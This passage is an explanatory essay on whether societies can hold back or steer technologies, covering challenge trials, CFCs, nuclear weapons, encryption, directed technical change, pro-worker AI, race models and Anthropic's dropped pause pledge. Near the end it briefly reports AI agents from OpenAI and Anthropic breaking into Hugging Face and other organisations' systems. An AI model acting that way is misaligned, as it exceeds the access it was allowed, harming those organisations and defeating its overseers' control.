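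In a human challenge trial, researchers give volunteers a vaccine and then deliberately expose them to the disease, instead of waiting to see who catches it. *Human Challenge Studies to Accelerate Coronavirus Vaccine Licensure* proposed this for COVID-19 in March 2020, and 38,000 people volunteered through one organisation. But the first such trial took place only after regulators had approved several vaccines. In AI Impacts' *Vaccine challenge trials* (2023), Heninger estimates that faster trials could have made vaccines available two months earlier, saving the United States $0.8 to $1.8 trillion and about 100,000 lives. When he instead compares death rates before and after vaccines arrived, he gets only 20,000 lives, though he thinks both estimates of lives saved are too low.

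The two-month estimate is doubtful because it assumes that researchers could have finished their preparations by July 2020. Heninger also writes that preparing a challenge trial usually takes 12 to 18 months, and eight at best. Even if preparations had started in January 2020, when scientists published the virus's genome, and taken only eight months, they would have finished in September. A two-month trial would then have ended in November, the same month Pfizer announced the results of its ordinary trial.

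Heninger's explanation for the delay is more convincing than his estimate of the harm it caused. In the United States, an institutional review board has to approve research on people. Congress created these boards in 1974, after scandals such as the Tuskegee syphilis study. People blame a board for approving a trial that goes badly, but hardly anyone notices when it rejects one that would have saved thousands of lives. Drug companies want faster trials, but the boards get none of the profits and little of the credit.

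### Who would have gained?

AI Impacts doubts whether these three cases show people resisting a strong temptation. The main reason, according to its overview of the cases, *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?*, is that it is unclear who could have captured the value. A technology might have been worth a trillion dollars to society but $10 billion to the people who had to decide about it.

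Geoengineering is the clearest example of a technology whose user would get only a small part of the benefit. Heninger estimates the net benefit to a large country at around $10 billion a year, which is at most a hundredth of his estimate of the benefit to the world. Similarly, a utility that replaces a coal plant with a reactor can't charge the neighbours for cleaner air. Pfizer or Moderna might have made billions more by selling a vaccine two months earlier, but that is uncertain because most of their customers would still have wanted it two months later.

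### Treaties and secret programmes

Governments have also tried to restrain one another. Their greatest success was in limiting chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases used in refrigerators and spray cans. AI Impacts' *Incentivized technologies not pursued* lists CFCs as a plausible case that the group has not investigated.

In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that CFCs would destroy stratospheric ozone, which protects living things from ultraviolet light. British scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica in 1985, and two years later governments agreed on the Montreal Protocol. The protocol first required wealthy countries to halve their use of the main CFCs, and later amendments required them to end it. Members restricted trade in CFCs with countries that stayed out, and a fund helped poorer countries switch to alternatives. Every member of the United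 Nations eventually joined.

The CFC phase-out was easier because a few companies made most of the world's CFCs and could also sell the replacements. DuPont, the largest producer, resisted regulation at first but later supported a phase-out. Scientists could also detect cheating by measuring the air. In 2018 they reported that emissions of one CFC had been rising for several years, and others soon traced much of the increase to eastern China. Emissions fell after the Chinese authorities cracked down.

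Nuclear weapons offered a much greater advantage, and early attempts to hold them back failed. In 1939 the physicist Leo Szilard asked colleagues to stop publishing findings on nuclear fission, and some journals agreed to withhold papers. Soviet physicists noticed that fission papers were disappearing from an American journal and took it as confirmation that a bomb was possible. In 1946 the United States proposed the Baruch Plan, under which an international body would control all dangerous nuclear activities. The Soviet Union rejected it as an attempt to preserve the American lead.

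The Non-Proliferation Treaty, in force since 1970, did better. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. According to one of them, the treaty became possible only once each superpower could destroy the other and both wanted to keep the weapons from spreading further.

Nine countries now have nuclear weapons, though in 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 could have them in the 1970s. Maas counts between 31 and 38 nuclear weapons programmes that governments started or considered, most of which they abandoned. The Non-Proliferation Treaty doesn't explain all of these decisions, since some governments could rely on American protection and some were probably never very serious about building weapons. But countries can also give up weapons they already have, as South Africa did when it dismantled the six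 bombs it had built.

The Biological Weapons Convention came into force in 1975 and now has 188 member states. Imperiale and Casadevall point out that no documented biological attack by one state on another has occurred since then. But the convention has no verification system, and the Soviet Union, one of its original members, secretly ran an enormous weapons programme. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military site in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. Officials blamed the deaths on contaminated meat, and Boris Yeltsin acknowledged the programme only in 1992. The convention may have discouraged states from using these weapons, but it's hard to tell, because they had rarely used them before 1975 either. Germs are unreliable on a battlefield and can infect the attacker's own troops.

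### Encryption

In the 1990s, the US government tried to limit the spread of strong encryption and failed. Export law treated encryption software as a weapon, so American companies sold foreign customers web browsers with only 40-bit keys. Such a key has about a trillion possible values, and in 1995 a French researcher broke one in eight days by trying them on ordinary workstations.

Meanwhile, anyone who wanted better encryption could get it. Phil Zimmermann had released a strong encryption program, PGP, for free in 1991, and copies soon spread abroad. Prosecutors investigated him for three years and then dropped the case. His supporters printed the program's source code in books, which they could legally export, and scanned it in Europe. American companies complained that they were losing sales to foreign rivals, and in 2000 the government lifted most of the controls.

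The controls did change the outcome, but for the worse. Many people outside the United States used weak encryption for years, and as late as 2015 researchers found that attackers could trick many websites into using the old export-grade keys.

### Where AI fits

Several features help to explain why restraint lasted in some of these cases and collapsed in others.

| Case | Private advantage | Substitutes | Visibility | Number of actors | Who enforced | How long it lasted |
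|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Geoengineering | Moderate for a large country | Cutting emissions, sea walls | High if deployed | Few | Scientists, funders, campaigners | Decades, but weaker since 2006 |
| Nuclear power | Moderate | Coal, gas, renewables | High | Dozens of countries | National governments and regulators | Decades in some countries |
| Challenge trials | Possibly billions of dollars | Ordinary trials | High | Few drug companies | Review boards | About a year for COVID-19 |
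| Recombinant DNA | Small at first, then large | Few | Low | Many laboratories | Scientists, then funders and cities | Moratorium under two years; rules continue |
| Human cloning | Small | Fertility treatment | Low | Many laboratories and clinics | National law, scientists | Since the 1990s |
| CFCs | Large, but producers could switch | Good | High, through air measurements | Few large producers | Governments, through trade limits | Since 1987 |
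| Nuclear weapons | Very large for some states | Alliances | Fairly high | Dozens of possible states | Great powers, inspectors | Since 1970, with exceptions |
| Biological weapons | Doubtful | Other weapons | Low | Many states | No standing inspectors | Since 1975, with a major violation |
| Encryption | Large | Foreign and free software | Very low | Anyone with a computer | US export officials | Until 2000, with many leaks |
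| Frontier AI | Very large | Narrower AI for some uses | Mixed | Few, but possibly growing | Mostly the companies, with some law | No lasting restraint across the industry |

AI is harder to hold back than earlier technologies mainly because companies can profit from it. AI Impacts expects companies to capture the value of AI more easily than anyone could capture the value of geoengineering or nuclear power. Maas notes that restraint was easier in the past when a technology required many steps before it yielded a profitable product. AI companies, by contrast, can sell each model while they develop the next.

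Substitutes would help in some fields if the most general AI systems were banned. A hospital, for example, doesn't need a general system to read scans, so it would lose little. But a government that wants a military advantage over its rivals may find nothing else as good.

A frontier model needs a large data centre and specialised chips, so several of the proposals Hatz reviews would control chips much as governments control the materials for nuclear bombs. However, while inspectors can recognise a nuclear plant early in its construction, AI Impacts points out that a data centre training an AI may be hard to tell from one updating a search engine.

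The number of actors may not stay small. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) cites an estimate that the computation needed to train an AI to a given level falls by two-thirds each year. At that rate, a model that takes 100,000 chips to train today would take about 3,700 of the same chips in three years. The amount of uranium needed for a bomb doesn't fall like this. And once a developer publishes a model's weights, people can copy them as easily as they copied PGP.

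In *The Closing Window*, Peter Barnett (2026) argues that the spread of hardware, better algorithms and the release of dangerous models could leave governments unable to restrain AI even if they wanted to. (He is not the Barnett who wrote the Mechanize essay.) He recommends acting early, because it may be impossible to know when the point of no return is near.

Some of the methods that worked before would be harder to use on AI. The taboo on geoengineering took hold when hardly anyone worked on it, whereas thousands of people have already built careers in AI. Limits on the sale of AI might slow its development less than limits on reactors slowed nuclear power, since companies can use unreleased models to build better ones. Review boards may be a more useful precedent. AI Impacts sees no particular reason why people would blame a regulator less for approving a dangerous AI than for approving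 a dangerous trial, but is unsure whether AI regulators would have incentives similar to those of review boards.

AI may also differ in how much restraint is enough. For someone worried about nuclear waste, two power plants are about twice as bad as one, so halving the number of plants solves half the problem. AI Impacts warns that a single powerful AI system might endanger the whole world, in which case the restraint countries achieved with nuclear power would not be enough. *An International Agreement* reaches a similar conclusion about superintelligence and calls for global enforcement.

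Even then, partial restraint could greatly reduce the risk, depending on how dangerous each system is. Suppose ten developers are each going to build a superintelligence, and each has an independent 5% chance of causing a global catastrophe. The chance of at least one catastrophe is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. Stopping nine of the ten cuts it to 5%. But if each system has a 90% chance of causing a catastrophe, stopping nine only cuts the risk from almost 100% to 90%. The outcome would then depend much more on how long the tenth developer took, and whether anyone used that time to make the system safer.

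## Can money and policy change which technologies get built?

A government that dislikes where a technology is heading can pay people to develop alternatives instead of banning it. Economists study how well this works as part of directed technical change, the theory of how prices, market size and policy determine which technologies innovators improve.

### Why research follows the leader

Acemoglu, Aghion and colleagues (2012), in *The Environment and Directed Technical Change*, modelled an economy that can use clean or dirty machines. Each scientist chooses which kind to work on. Success makes a machine better by a fixed percentage, and the scientist profits from the improved machine for one period. Scientists therefore compare the expected profit from clean research, Π_c, with that from dirty research, Π_d:

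Π_c / Π_d = (η_c / η_d) × (p_c / p_d)^(1/(1−α)) × (L_c / L_d) × (A_c / A_d)

Here η is the chance that research succeeds, p is the price of what the machines produce, L is the number of workers using them, and A is how good the machines already are. The number α, between 0 and 1, measures how much production relies on machines. When the ratio is above 1, clean research pays better.

Higher prices encourage research on the less developed technology, whose output is scarcer. But improvements to the more advanced technology have more buyers, because more workers use its machines, and a 10% improvement is worth more on a machine that is already good. If customers can easily switch between clean and dirty products, these advantages outweigh the difference in price. An economy that starts with much better dirty machines then puts all its research into them, which makes them better still, even if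 every scientist would prefer clean air.

Inventors seem to respond to prices. Acemoglu and colleagues cite research finding that air conditioners got cheaper while energy prices were stable and became more efficient after oil prices jumped. They also cite the economist David Popp, who found that energy prices affected how many energy-saving inventions people patented between 1970 and 1994. *Directed Technical Change and Environmental Economics* (2022), a review of the field, reports ample such evidence. In a separate review, Acemoglu, Aghion and colleagues describe evidence that firms' choices between green and dirty innovation are path-dependent.

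### When a temporary subsidy is enough

If the government in this model subsidises clean research heavily enough to attract every scientist, clean machines improve while dirty ones stay as they are. Once clean machines are far enough ahead, scientists can make more money by improving them than by improving dirty ones, so the government can end the subsidy without losing the scientists.

Whether this also ends the pollution depends on how readily buyers switch from dirty goods to clean ones, which economists measure with the elasticity of substitution, ε. If ε is 3, a 1% rise in the price of dirty goods relative to clean ones cuts their relative use by about 3%. Acemoglu and colleagues show that a temporary subsidy can prevent an environmental disaster if ε is at least 1/(1−α), which is 1.5 when α is a third, and the environment starts in good enough condition. If ε is between 1 and 1.5, the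 subsidy still redirects all the research, but dirty production keeps growing with the economy, so the government has to regulate it permanently. If ε is below 1, people need both kinds of goods together, so no subsidy to clean research can prevent the disaster, and the economy has to stop growing to avoid it.

Delaying the subsidy prolongs the slow growth during the switch. Suppose α is a third, ε is 3, and research improves machines by 10% per period. If dirty machines are twice as good as clean ones when the subsidy starts, their formula implies that the economy will need three periods to grow as much as it would otherwise have grown in one. If the government waits about seven periods, dirty machines will be four times as good, and the same growth will take five periods.

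Acemoglu and colleagues recommend both a carbon tax and a research subsidy. A tax alone could redirect research, but it would have to be so high that it did unnecessary damage to the rest of the economy.

### Learning curves and solar power

Manufacturers also improve a technology by making it. Suppose a new product costs $100, its cost falls by 20% each time the total number ever made doubles, and a rival product costs $50. After three doublings the new product costs 100 × 0.8³, or $51.20. It matches its rival after about 3.1 doublings, when manufacturers have made 8.6 times as many as at the start. If they had made a million at the start, a government could cover the difference in cost until that point for about $107 million, or $14 per additional unit, and then stop.

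The number of doublings needed depends heavily on how fast the cost falls and on the rival's price. If the cost falls by only 10% with each doubling, manufacturers need 6.6 doublings, or 96 times as many units. If the rival's price also falls, to $25, they need 6.2 doublings at the original 20% rate.

For more than forty years, the price of solar panels fell by about 20% each time cumulative production doubled. Bell Labs demonstrated a practical silicon solar cell in 1954, and the first important customers were satellite builders, who had few other ways to generate electricity in orbit. In 1976 solar panels still cost around $100 per watt in today's money. After the oil crisis of 1973, the American and Japanese governments funded solar research, and the American government also bought panels. The Reagan administration cut American solar funding in the 1980s, but Japan began subsidising rooftop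 panels in 1994.

Germany then created a much larger market. Under a law passed in 2000, grid operators had to buy solar electricity for twenty years at a fixed price of about 50 euro cents per kilowatt-hour, several times the market rate. Chinese companies built factories to supply the Germans, often with cheap loans and help from local governments. In 2011 China began to guarantee prices for electricity from its own solar plants. By 2019 panels cost about 40 cents per watt.

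Germans paid a lot for this through a surcharge on their electricity bills. The surcharge, which also covered wind and other renewables, reached almost 7 cents per kilowatt-hour in 2017. Q-Cells, once the world's largest maker of solar cells, filed for insolvency in 2012 because it couldn't compete with Chinese factories. Much of the benefit went to people in other countries, who could buy cheap panels without having paid for the learning.

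It is hard to say how much of the fall in cost these policies caused. Lower prices also increase demand, so falling costs caused some of the growth in output, and solar manufacturers borrowed techniques from the chip industry. But few people would have bought panels at the prices charged in 2000 without a subsidy, so governments probably brought cheap solar power forward by many years.

Drago calls renewable energy one of the most profound examples of differential technology development in history. Renewables produced about a third of the world's electricity in 2024, with solar at about 7%. Drago's figure of close to half is nearer to their share of generating capacity. Solar panels can substitute well for a coal plant in the middle of the day, but they need batteries to do so at night, which add to the cost.

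### Building the protection first

Solar power replaces something harmful, but people can also speed up defences against a harm. Nick Bostrom recommended this in 2002, arguing that even if we can't permanently stop a dangerous technology, we can try to delay it and speed up whatever protects us from it. *Differential Technology Development* (2022), by Jonas Sandbrink and colleagues, develops the idea by distinguishing three kinds of protective technology. A safety technology makes a dangerous technology less dangerous, as an automatic shutdown system does for a reactor. A defensive technology limits the harm from outside, as a vaccine does, and a substitute makes the dangerous technology unnecessary.

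Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain, proposed defensive acceleration, or d/acc, in 2023. He wants people to build technologies that help defenders more than attackers, such as air filters against pandemics and software that mathematicians can prove secure. One attraction is that nobody has to decide who can be trusted with tools like these.

Suppose a dangerous technology brings a 2% chance of catastrophe each year until somebody develops a defence. If that takes five years, the total risk is 1 − 0.98⁵, or 9.6%. If extra funding shortens it to two years, the risk is 1 − 0.98², or 4.0%. Delaying the dangerous technology by three years would help just as much, as long as work on the defence continued at its original pace. But if the extra research also gave attackers new ideas and raised the annual risk to 5%, the risk over two years would be 9.8%, slightly higher than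 without the extra funding.

This is a serious problem in AI, where the same research often serves both purposes. The hunt for security flaws is one example. Another is the training that makes a model follow instructions safely, which also makes it a better product. A funder can ask who will get a particular result first and what they could do with it, rather than sort whole fields into protective and dangerous ones. For example, speeding up work on software that only installs repairs is safer than speeding up work on software that finds flaws. It also matters when people start using a defence, which may be long after its invention, because an attacker needs only one hospital that hasn't installed the repair.

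### AI that helps workers

Acemoglu has also applied the economics of direction to AI. In *Building pro-worker artificial intelligence*, Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson (2026) want more AI that makes people's skills more valuable by extending what they can do. Two of the three tools they imagine for aircraft mechanics might both keep planes flying, but they affect the value of a mechanic's skills differently. One watches through a camera on the user's hard hat and gives instructions so detailed that "any kid with a screwdriver" could do the work, which makes a mechanic's training much less valuable. The other suggests tests and repairs to a trained mechanic, who still needs experience to use it well, and also creates practice cases.

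Acemoglu and colleagues think AI is better suited to helping people than to replacing them, because an assistant can make mistakes and still be useful, while a system that works alone has to be almost flawless. This argument gets weaker as AI becomes more reliable, but they doubt that AI will soon match people at everything.

Acemoglu and colleagues claim that the market neglects AI that assists workers, even though it is useful. One reason they give is that managers may want workers to be easier to replace. Suppose a firm produces $100 of value, of which its workers get $40 and its owners get $60. A machine that lowers the total to $95 but cuts wages to $25 would leave the owners with $70, so they would buy it even though it made the firm less productive. AI developers have also built their businesses around selling automation, and many regard a machine that exceeds all human abilities as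 the field's highest goal. Acemoglu and colleagues admit that no authoritative estimates exist of how much investment goes to each kind of AI, so their claim rests partly on anecdotes.

It can also be hard to tell which tools help workers. In *Steering AI to Enhance Jobs and Prepare for Future Transformation*, written for the Institute for New Economic Thinking, the economist Anton Korinek recommends augmented-reality devices that guide less-skilled workers through complex tasks step by step. That sounds much like the hard-hat tool, which Acemoglu and colleagues call an "Automator". Such a device would help newcomers but might hurt trained mechanics. The economist Joshua Gans, in *WTF is pro-worker AI*, points out that schools have the same effect. Universal education took away the premium people earned for reading when only a few could do it, but hardly anyone thinks that made education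 bad for workers.

Similar software can also serve opposite purposes. Acemoglu and colleagues praise Empowerment Companion, an assistant that talks cleaners through their work orders and checks the results by camera. They guess that it differs little technically from the app Amazon uses to hire, monitor and dismiss delivery drivers. A subsidy for workplace assistants could fund either kind.

### Taxes, purchases and tests

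Gans complains that the nine policies Acemoglu and colleagues propose are mostly ones they would favor anyway, with no clear link to a market failure. That criticism is fair for some of them, such as looser occupational licensing, but less so for tax reform. Suppose a worker and a machine can do the same job for $50,000 a year before tax, and taxes add 25% to the cost of the worker and 5% to that of the machine. After tax, the worker costs $62,500 and the machine $52,500. A firm would save money by using the machine even if it cost 15% more to build and run. Equal taxes would remove that bias without requiring officials to decide which tools are good for workers.

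Governments also have influence as customers. Americans spent about 18% of GDP on health care and 6% on education in 2023, and public money paid for much of both. Acemoglu and colleagues consider these the most promising sectors, because teachers and nurses have to adapt to each person they help. For instance, a school district could buy software that shows a teacher which pupils are stuck and on what, instead of software that replaces lessons. INET adds that agencies could ask research grant applicants how their work would affect different kinds of workers, and that companies could give workers' representatives a say in which technology to adopt.

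Benchmarks, the standard tests for comparing AI systems, may be a cheaper way to influence research. Kulveit, Leech and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that testing AI alone against people encourages developers to build replacements for people. They propose also measuring how much a person can achieve with the AI. The results can differ. In one study they cite, making a model more accurate on its own could make a human-AI team less effective, because people found the model harder to predict. Tests with people are slow and expensive, so Kulveit and colleagues would use simulated users during development and save real ones for systems close to release. However, a developer could use such a test to learn which parts of a job still need a person, and automate those next.

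### The narrowing of AI research

An early lead can also reinforce itself within AI research. Klinger, Mateos-Garcia and Statholoupoulos (2022), in *A narrowing of AI research?*, used software to sort AI preprints by topic and found that the variety of topics had stopped growing in recent years. Papers with authors from companies covered a narrower range than academic papers and had more influence. Company researchers concentrated on deep learning, which trains large neural networks on a lot of data, and did less work on other methods, ethics and uses such as health.

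Luck played a part in deep learning's success. Researchers had worked out many of the main ideas by the 1980s, but they lacked the hardware to use them at scale until companies developed graphics chips for video games. Success then attracted money for more data and computers, which made deep learning more successful. A researcher who keeps working on an alternative gets little of the benefit if others need it later, so too few people do this work.

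Klinger and colleagues published their paper before ChatGPT came out, and some of the weaknesses of deep learning they worried about look less serious now. Research may have narrowed partly because deep learning was better than the alternatives. But a slower method whose workings people could check might have been safer, and so a better choice for society. Nobody knows how good such a method could have become with the same investment.

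### Would full automation win anyway?

Barnett and colleagues consider assistance versus automation a false choice. They think AI will help workers only while its abilities are limited, and that systems that replace workers entirely will eventually be much more competitive.

Drago, whose company Workshop Labs builds AI for individual users, answers with the example of solar power. He expects assistants to improve quickly because they have more potential customers than automation does, and he thinks people will pay for tools that keep them employable. He wants developers to start building these tools now, while most people still have wages to spend. He also cited the unreliability of autonomous agents in 2025, but that argument is much weaker now.

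One weakness of the comparison with solar power is that an assistant always comes with a person who needs to be paid. Suppose a job can be done either by a worker who costs $40 an hour and uses $60 of AI an hour, or by an autonomous system that costs $100 an hour. If both kinds of AI become 90% cheaper, the assisted worker costs $46 an hour and the autonomous system costs $10. Making the assistant even cheaper can't close that gap, because the worker's wage alone is $40. The assisted worker stays competitive only by contributing something the machine can't, such as better judgement or a human presence that customers will pay for.

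The other weakness is that the climate model assumes research on dirty machines does nothing for clean ones, and vice versa. That is roughly true of coal furnaces and solar panels, but assistants and autonomous agents can run on the same underlying AI model. A subsidy for assistants could therefore pay for some of the research needed to replace the people who use them. A subsidy for the parts that only assistants need, such as training materials for nurses, would have less of this effect.

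Still, steering could be worthwhile for years even if it can't prevent automation in the long run. *Steering Technological Progress* (Korinek and Stiglitz, 2026) models what happens as technology makes labour less valuable. In the model, the benefits of steering innovation toward workers rise at first and then decline. Past that point, governments do better to redistribute income and steer technology toward human well-being instead of productivity. The benefits are also larger where the social safety net works badly. INET treats steering partly as a way to gain time to build new institutions, such as an income for everyone that grows with the income machines generate. How much time it could gain depends on how fast AI improves, so a policy that takes ten years to work may take effect only after redistribution has become more useful.

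### What policy has changed so far

There is little evidence yet that any of these policies has changed the general direction of AI research. Without good estimates of how investment is split between assistance and automation, a shift would be hard to notice and even harder to attribute to a policy. Kulveit and colleagues report that Anthropic classified 52% of the tasks people used its models for as augmenting human work in 2026, up from 47% in 2025. But these figures describe how customers use existing models, and no policy obviously caused the change.

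Governments have had clearer effects on individual tools. The US patent office worked with a contractor to build a search tool that finds earlier inventions similar to the ones an examiner has marked as relevant. Before, examiners could spend a whole day going through thousands of documents for one application. By June 2024 almost 80% of them had used at least one of the office's AI search features. Acemoglu and colleagues tentatively count the tool as a success for workers, if examiners use the time it saves to make better judgements. If they only do the same work faster, the office may eventually need fewer of them.

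Prizes can steer research toward defence. In August 2025 DARPA, the US military's research agency, finished a two-year contest for AI systems that find and repair flaws in software. The finalists' systems found 54 flaws the organisers had planted and repaired 43 of them. They also found 18 real flaws. Because DARPA rewarded repairs, the teams had a reason to work on something attackers don't need. General-purpose models have since become very good at the same work, so the contest may have brought these tools forward by only a year or two.

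US tax policy has moved in the opposite direction from what Acemoglu and Korinek recommend. In July 2025 Congress permanently allowed companies to deduct the full cost of new equipment in the year they buy it, which makes machines cheaper relative to workers.

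## Does competition leave developers and states free to choose?

Congress could reverse its tax policy without another country's agreement. Slowing frontier AI is harder to do alone, because a company that delays its next model may lose customers to a rival, and a country that holds its companies back may lose a military advantage. Even if every developer and government would prefer a slower or safer course, each may be unwilling to take it unless the others do too.

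This objection to steering is narrower than technological determinism. It requires only a few parties who each choose sensibly and end up with a result none of them wanted. It can hold without a fixed tech tree or the long process of selection that Dafoe calls military-economic adaptationism. Whether the parties end up with such a result depends on what each gains by racing while the others slow down.

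### Two games with different answers

Imagine two developers, each of which can slow down or race. The table shows how many points a developer gets in two well-known games.

| Game | Both slow | It races alone | It slows alone | Both race |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 3 | 4 | 1 | 2 |
| Stag hunt | 4 | 3 | 1 | 2 |

In the prisoner's dilemma, a developer does better by racing whatever its rival does. If the rival slows down, racing earns 4 points instead of 3, and if the rival races, it earns 2 instead of 1. So both race and get 2 points each, although they would have got 3 each if both had slowed down.

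The stag hunt takes its name from hunters who can catch a stag only together but can each catch a hare alone. In this game, a developer's best choice depends on how much it trusts its rival to slow down. If it thinks the rival will slow down with probability p, slowing is worth 4p + 1(1 − p), or 1 + 3p, on average. Racing is worth 3p + 2(1 − p), or 2 + p. Slowing is therefore better whenever p is above 50%. Two developers with the same preferences will both slow down if they trust each other and both race if they don't.

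Whether AI competition is closer to a prisoner's dilemma or a stag hunt depends largely on what developers expect to win. A developer who thinks superintelligence will obey whoever builds it first, and give them power over everyone else, is in something like a prisoner's dilemma. One who thinks a rushed superintelligence would probably destroy its makers too is closer to a stag hunt. Public statements don't help much to tell them apart, because players of both games would rather everyone slowed down than everyone raced. Amodei called for a slower pace in September 2026, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, agreed, but their statements are consistent with either game.

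### A model of the race

In these games a developer either races or doesn't, but real developers can take more or less care. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race in which n teams each choose a level of safety, s, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Each team also has a capability, c, a random number between 0 and µ. The team with the highest c − s builds the first powerful AI. The AI works with probability equal to that team's s, and otherwise it causes a disaster.

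A team gets 1 point if its own AI works, nothing if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if a rival's AI works, where e is the enmity between teams. If e is 0, a team doesn't care who wins, and if e is 1, it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose no team knows any team's capability, including its own, so they all choose the same safety level s. A team that cuts its safety by a small amount, ε, raises its chance of winning by ε/µ. Winning instead of letting a rival win is worth s × e. But the cut also adds ε to the chance of disaster if the team wins, which it does 1/n of the time. The gain and the loss balance when s = µ/(en). At that level, no team can do better by changing its own safety while the others keep theirs. The chance of disaster is then 1 − µ/(en), or zero if µ is at least en.

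Armstrong and colleagues derive similar formulas for teams that know their own capability and for teams that know everyone's. The next table shows the results of all three formulas when µ is 2, which means that the largest possible difference in capability matters twice as much as abandoning every precaution.

| Teams | Enmity | Risk if nobody knows any capability | Risk if each knows its own | Risk if everyone knows all |
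|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
| 5 | 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

More enmity between teams makes the race more dangerous, and adding teams usually does too. The exception is when teams know only their own capability and capability matters a great deal. Then only weak teams cut corners on safety, and a weak team is less likely to win against four rivals than against one. With µ, the importance of capability, at 5 and enmity at 0.5, going from two teams to five lowers the risk from 3.0% to 1.3%.

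Surprisingly, information about capability makes the race more dangerous, because a team that learns it is weak has a reason to gamble. If everyone's capability is known, the leader always wins, and it sets its safety level at its lead over the second team divided by the enmity between the teams, up to a maximum of 1. With enmity at 1 and a lead of 0.3, the leader takes a 70% risk of disaster. With half the enmity and the same lead, the risk would be 40%.

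These percentages aren't forecasts. Armstrong and colleagues acknowledge that they gave every team the same level of enmity toward the others and left out uncertainty about how safe a team's work is. They also assume a single finish line, after which only the winner's AI can do harm. But in July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models, though no one had won a race. In the model, safety only slows a team down, whereas in practice a bank may well pay more for an agent that stays out of files it has no permission to open. The model also leaves out contracts between teams and government fines. It is most useful for identifying what to change, such as the enmity between teams or the advantage they get from skimping on safety.

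### Anthropic's pledge to pause

Anthropic, founded partly out of concern about safety, once promised to slow down even if its competitors did not. Its Responsible Scaling Policy of September 2023 listed the safeguards it would need before building or releasing models with certain dangerous abilities. Anthropic would pause if its models developed those abilities before the safeguards were ready.

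The first version of Anthropic's pledge already allowed looser rules in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state racing toward a catastrophe. A 2024 revision let the company lower its safeguards if another developer passed the same danger threshold without them. OpenAI added a similar exception to its safety framework in 2025.

Anthropic dropped the pledge in version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026. It now says it would consider delaying a dangerous model if it had a significant lead, but it no longer promises to stop while competitors keep going. The new policy separates what Anthropic will do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do. It also commits the company to publish safety goals and regular reports on the risks of its models.

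Anthropic argued that if careful developers paused and careless ones did not, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful ones could no longer do safety research on the best models. It also said that tests had proved too ambiguous to show when a model crossed a threshold, and that a company might be unable to achieve the strictest safeguards, such as security against a hostile state's spies, without government help. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told TIME that it would not have helped anyone for Anthropic to stop training models.

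Critics replied that a promise to pause matters most when rivals are still racing, and Anthropic no longer intends to pause in that situation. The newsletter Transformer called the change the end of voluntary pauses. Chris Painter of METR, who had read a draft, saw the change as evidence that methods for controlling risk weren't keeping up with the models. He worried that without fixed thresholds the danger could grow gradually, with no single moment that raised an alarm.

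The critics are right that the new condition makes the promise much weaker, but Anthropic has a point that a pause by one company can achieve little. If its nearest rival is two months behind and will build the same dangerous model anyway, a six-month pause by Anthropic delays that model's arrival by only two months. A pause could do more if it persuaded other developers to join or legislators to act, but by adding the condition, Anthropic also gave up that chance.

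Anthropic never announced a halt to training under its old pledge, so nobody knows whether it would have kept the pledge if that had required a large sacrifice. Competition has not prevented smaller sacrifices. Both Anthropic and OpenAI stopped some of their training for weeks in the summer of 2026, after their agents had broken into other organisations' systems.

### Would China overtake a slower United States?

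American companies could all slow down together if Congress made them. The usual objection is that Chinese developers would keep going at the same speed and take the lead. In December 2026 ChinaTalk, a newsletter on China and technology, concluded that a slowdown would shrink the American lead by less than many people think.

One estimate puts Chinese developers about six to seven months behind American ones. It relies mainly on data from Epoch AI, a research group, which found that Chinese models have trailed the best American ones by seven months on average. Epoch dates models by their public release, but American companies often keep their best models internal for months, while Chinese companies tend to release theirs quickly. A ChinaTalk article therefore suggests adding about two months to the American lead, making it eight or nine.

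Part of China's progress comes from following closely behind the United States. One method is distillation, in which a developer trains its model on the output of a better one. Chinese developers can also copy techniques that American companies have already shown to work, or wait for the price of training data to fall. The newsletter ChinaTalk calls this "drafting", after cyclists who save energy by riding behind someone else, and estimates that China would be 13 to 14 months behind without it.

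That estimate rests on work by IFP, a think tank. IFP calculates that the top American developers have about 16 times as much compute as the top Chinese ones. Based on how capabilities have grown with compute in the past, this should give the Americans a lead of about 13 months. IFP then estimates that distillation cuts that lead by about 6.5 months. ChinaTalk admits that the evidence for this, such as experiments by the Chinese developer DeepSeek, is scarce. The remaining 6.5 months are close to the gap that Epoch measured, which is mildly reassuring.

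The same figures give a rough idea of how much limits on compute would shorten the American lead. Sixteen is four doublings, so if each doubling adds the same amount of time to the 13-month lead, it adds about 3.25 months. American developers would therefore lose about a quarter of their lead if they gave up half their compute, and about half of it if they gave up three quarters. ChinaTalk also expects such limits to eliminate a good part of the lead, but probably not all of it. If American developers halted completely, Chinese developers would catch up in roughly 7 to 14 months, depending on how much they could still learn from existing models.

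Holding finished models back longer before release might disadvantage the United States even less. If American companies kept each model internal for another six months, Chinese developers would have to wait six months longer to learn from it. They might catch up with the models customers can buy while still trailing the ones American companies have built but not released.

This argument holds only while Chinese developers can learn from American models. Anthropic says its new safeguards, which include hiding its models' full reasoning, have cut the data that distillers collect by 90 to 99%. If that lasts, the American lead should grow, but delaying releases would do less to hold back Chinese developers. They can still learn from a coding agent's actions, which remain visible to the user even if its reasoning is hidden. ChinaTalk attributes to Alibaba a campaign, focused on software engineering,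 of 151 million exchanges with American models.

Faster progress makes all these estimates less certain. If American companies agreed not to automate their research and Chinese companies automated theirs, the Chinese companies might advance much faster than you would expect from their compute. ChinaTalk thinks China is closest to the United States in automated coding.

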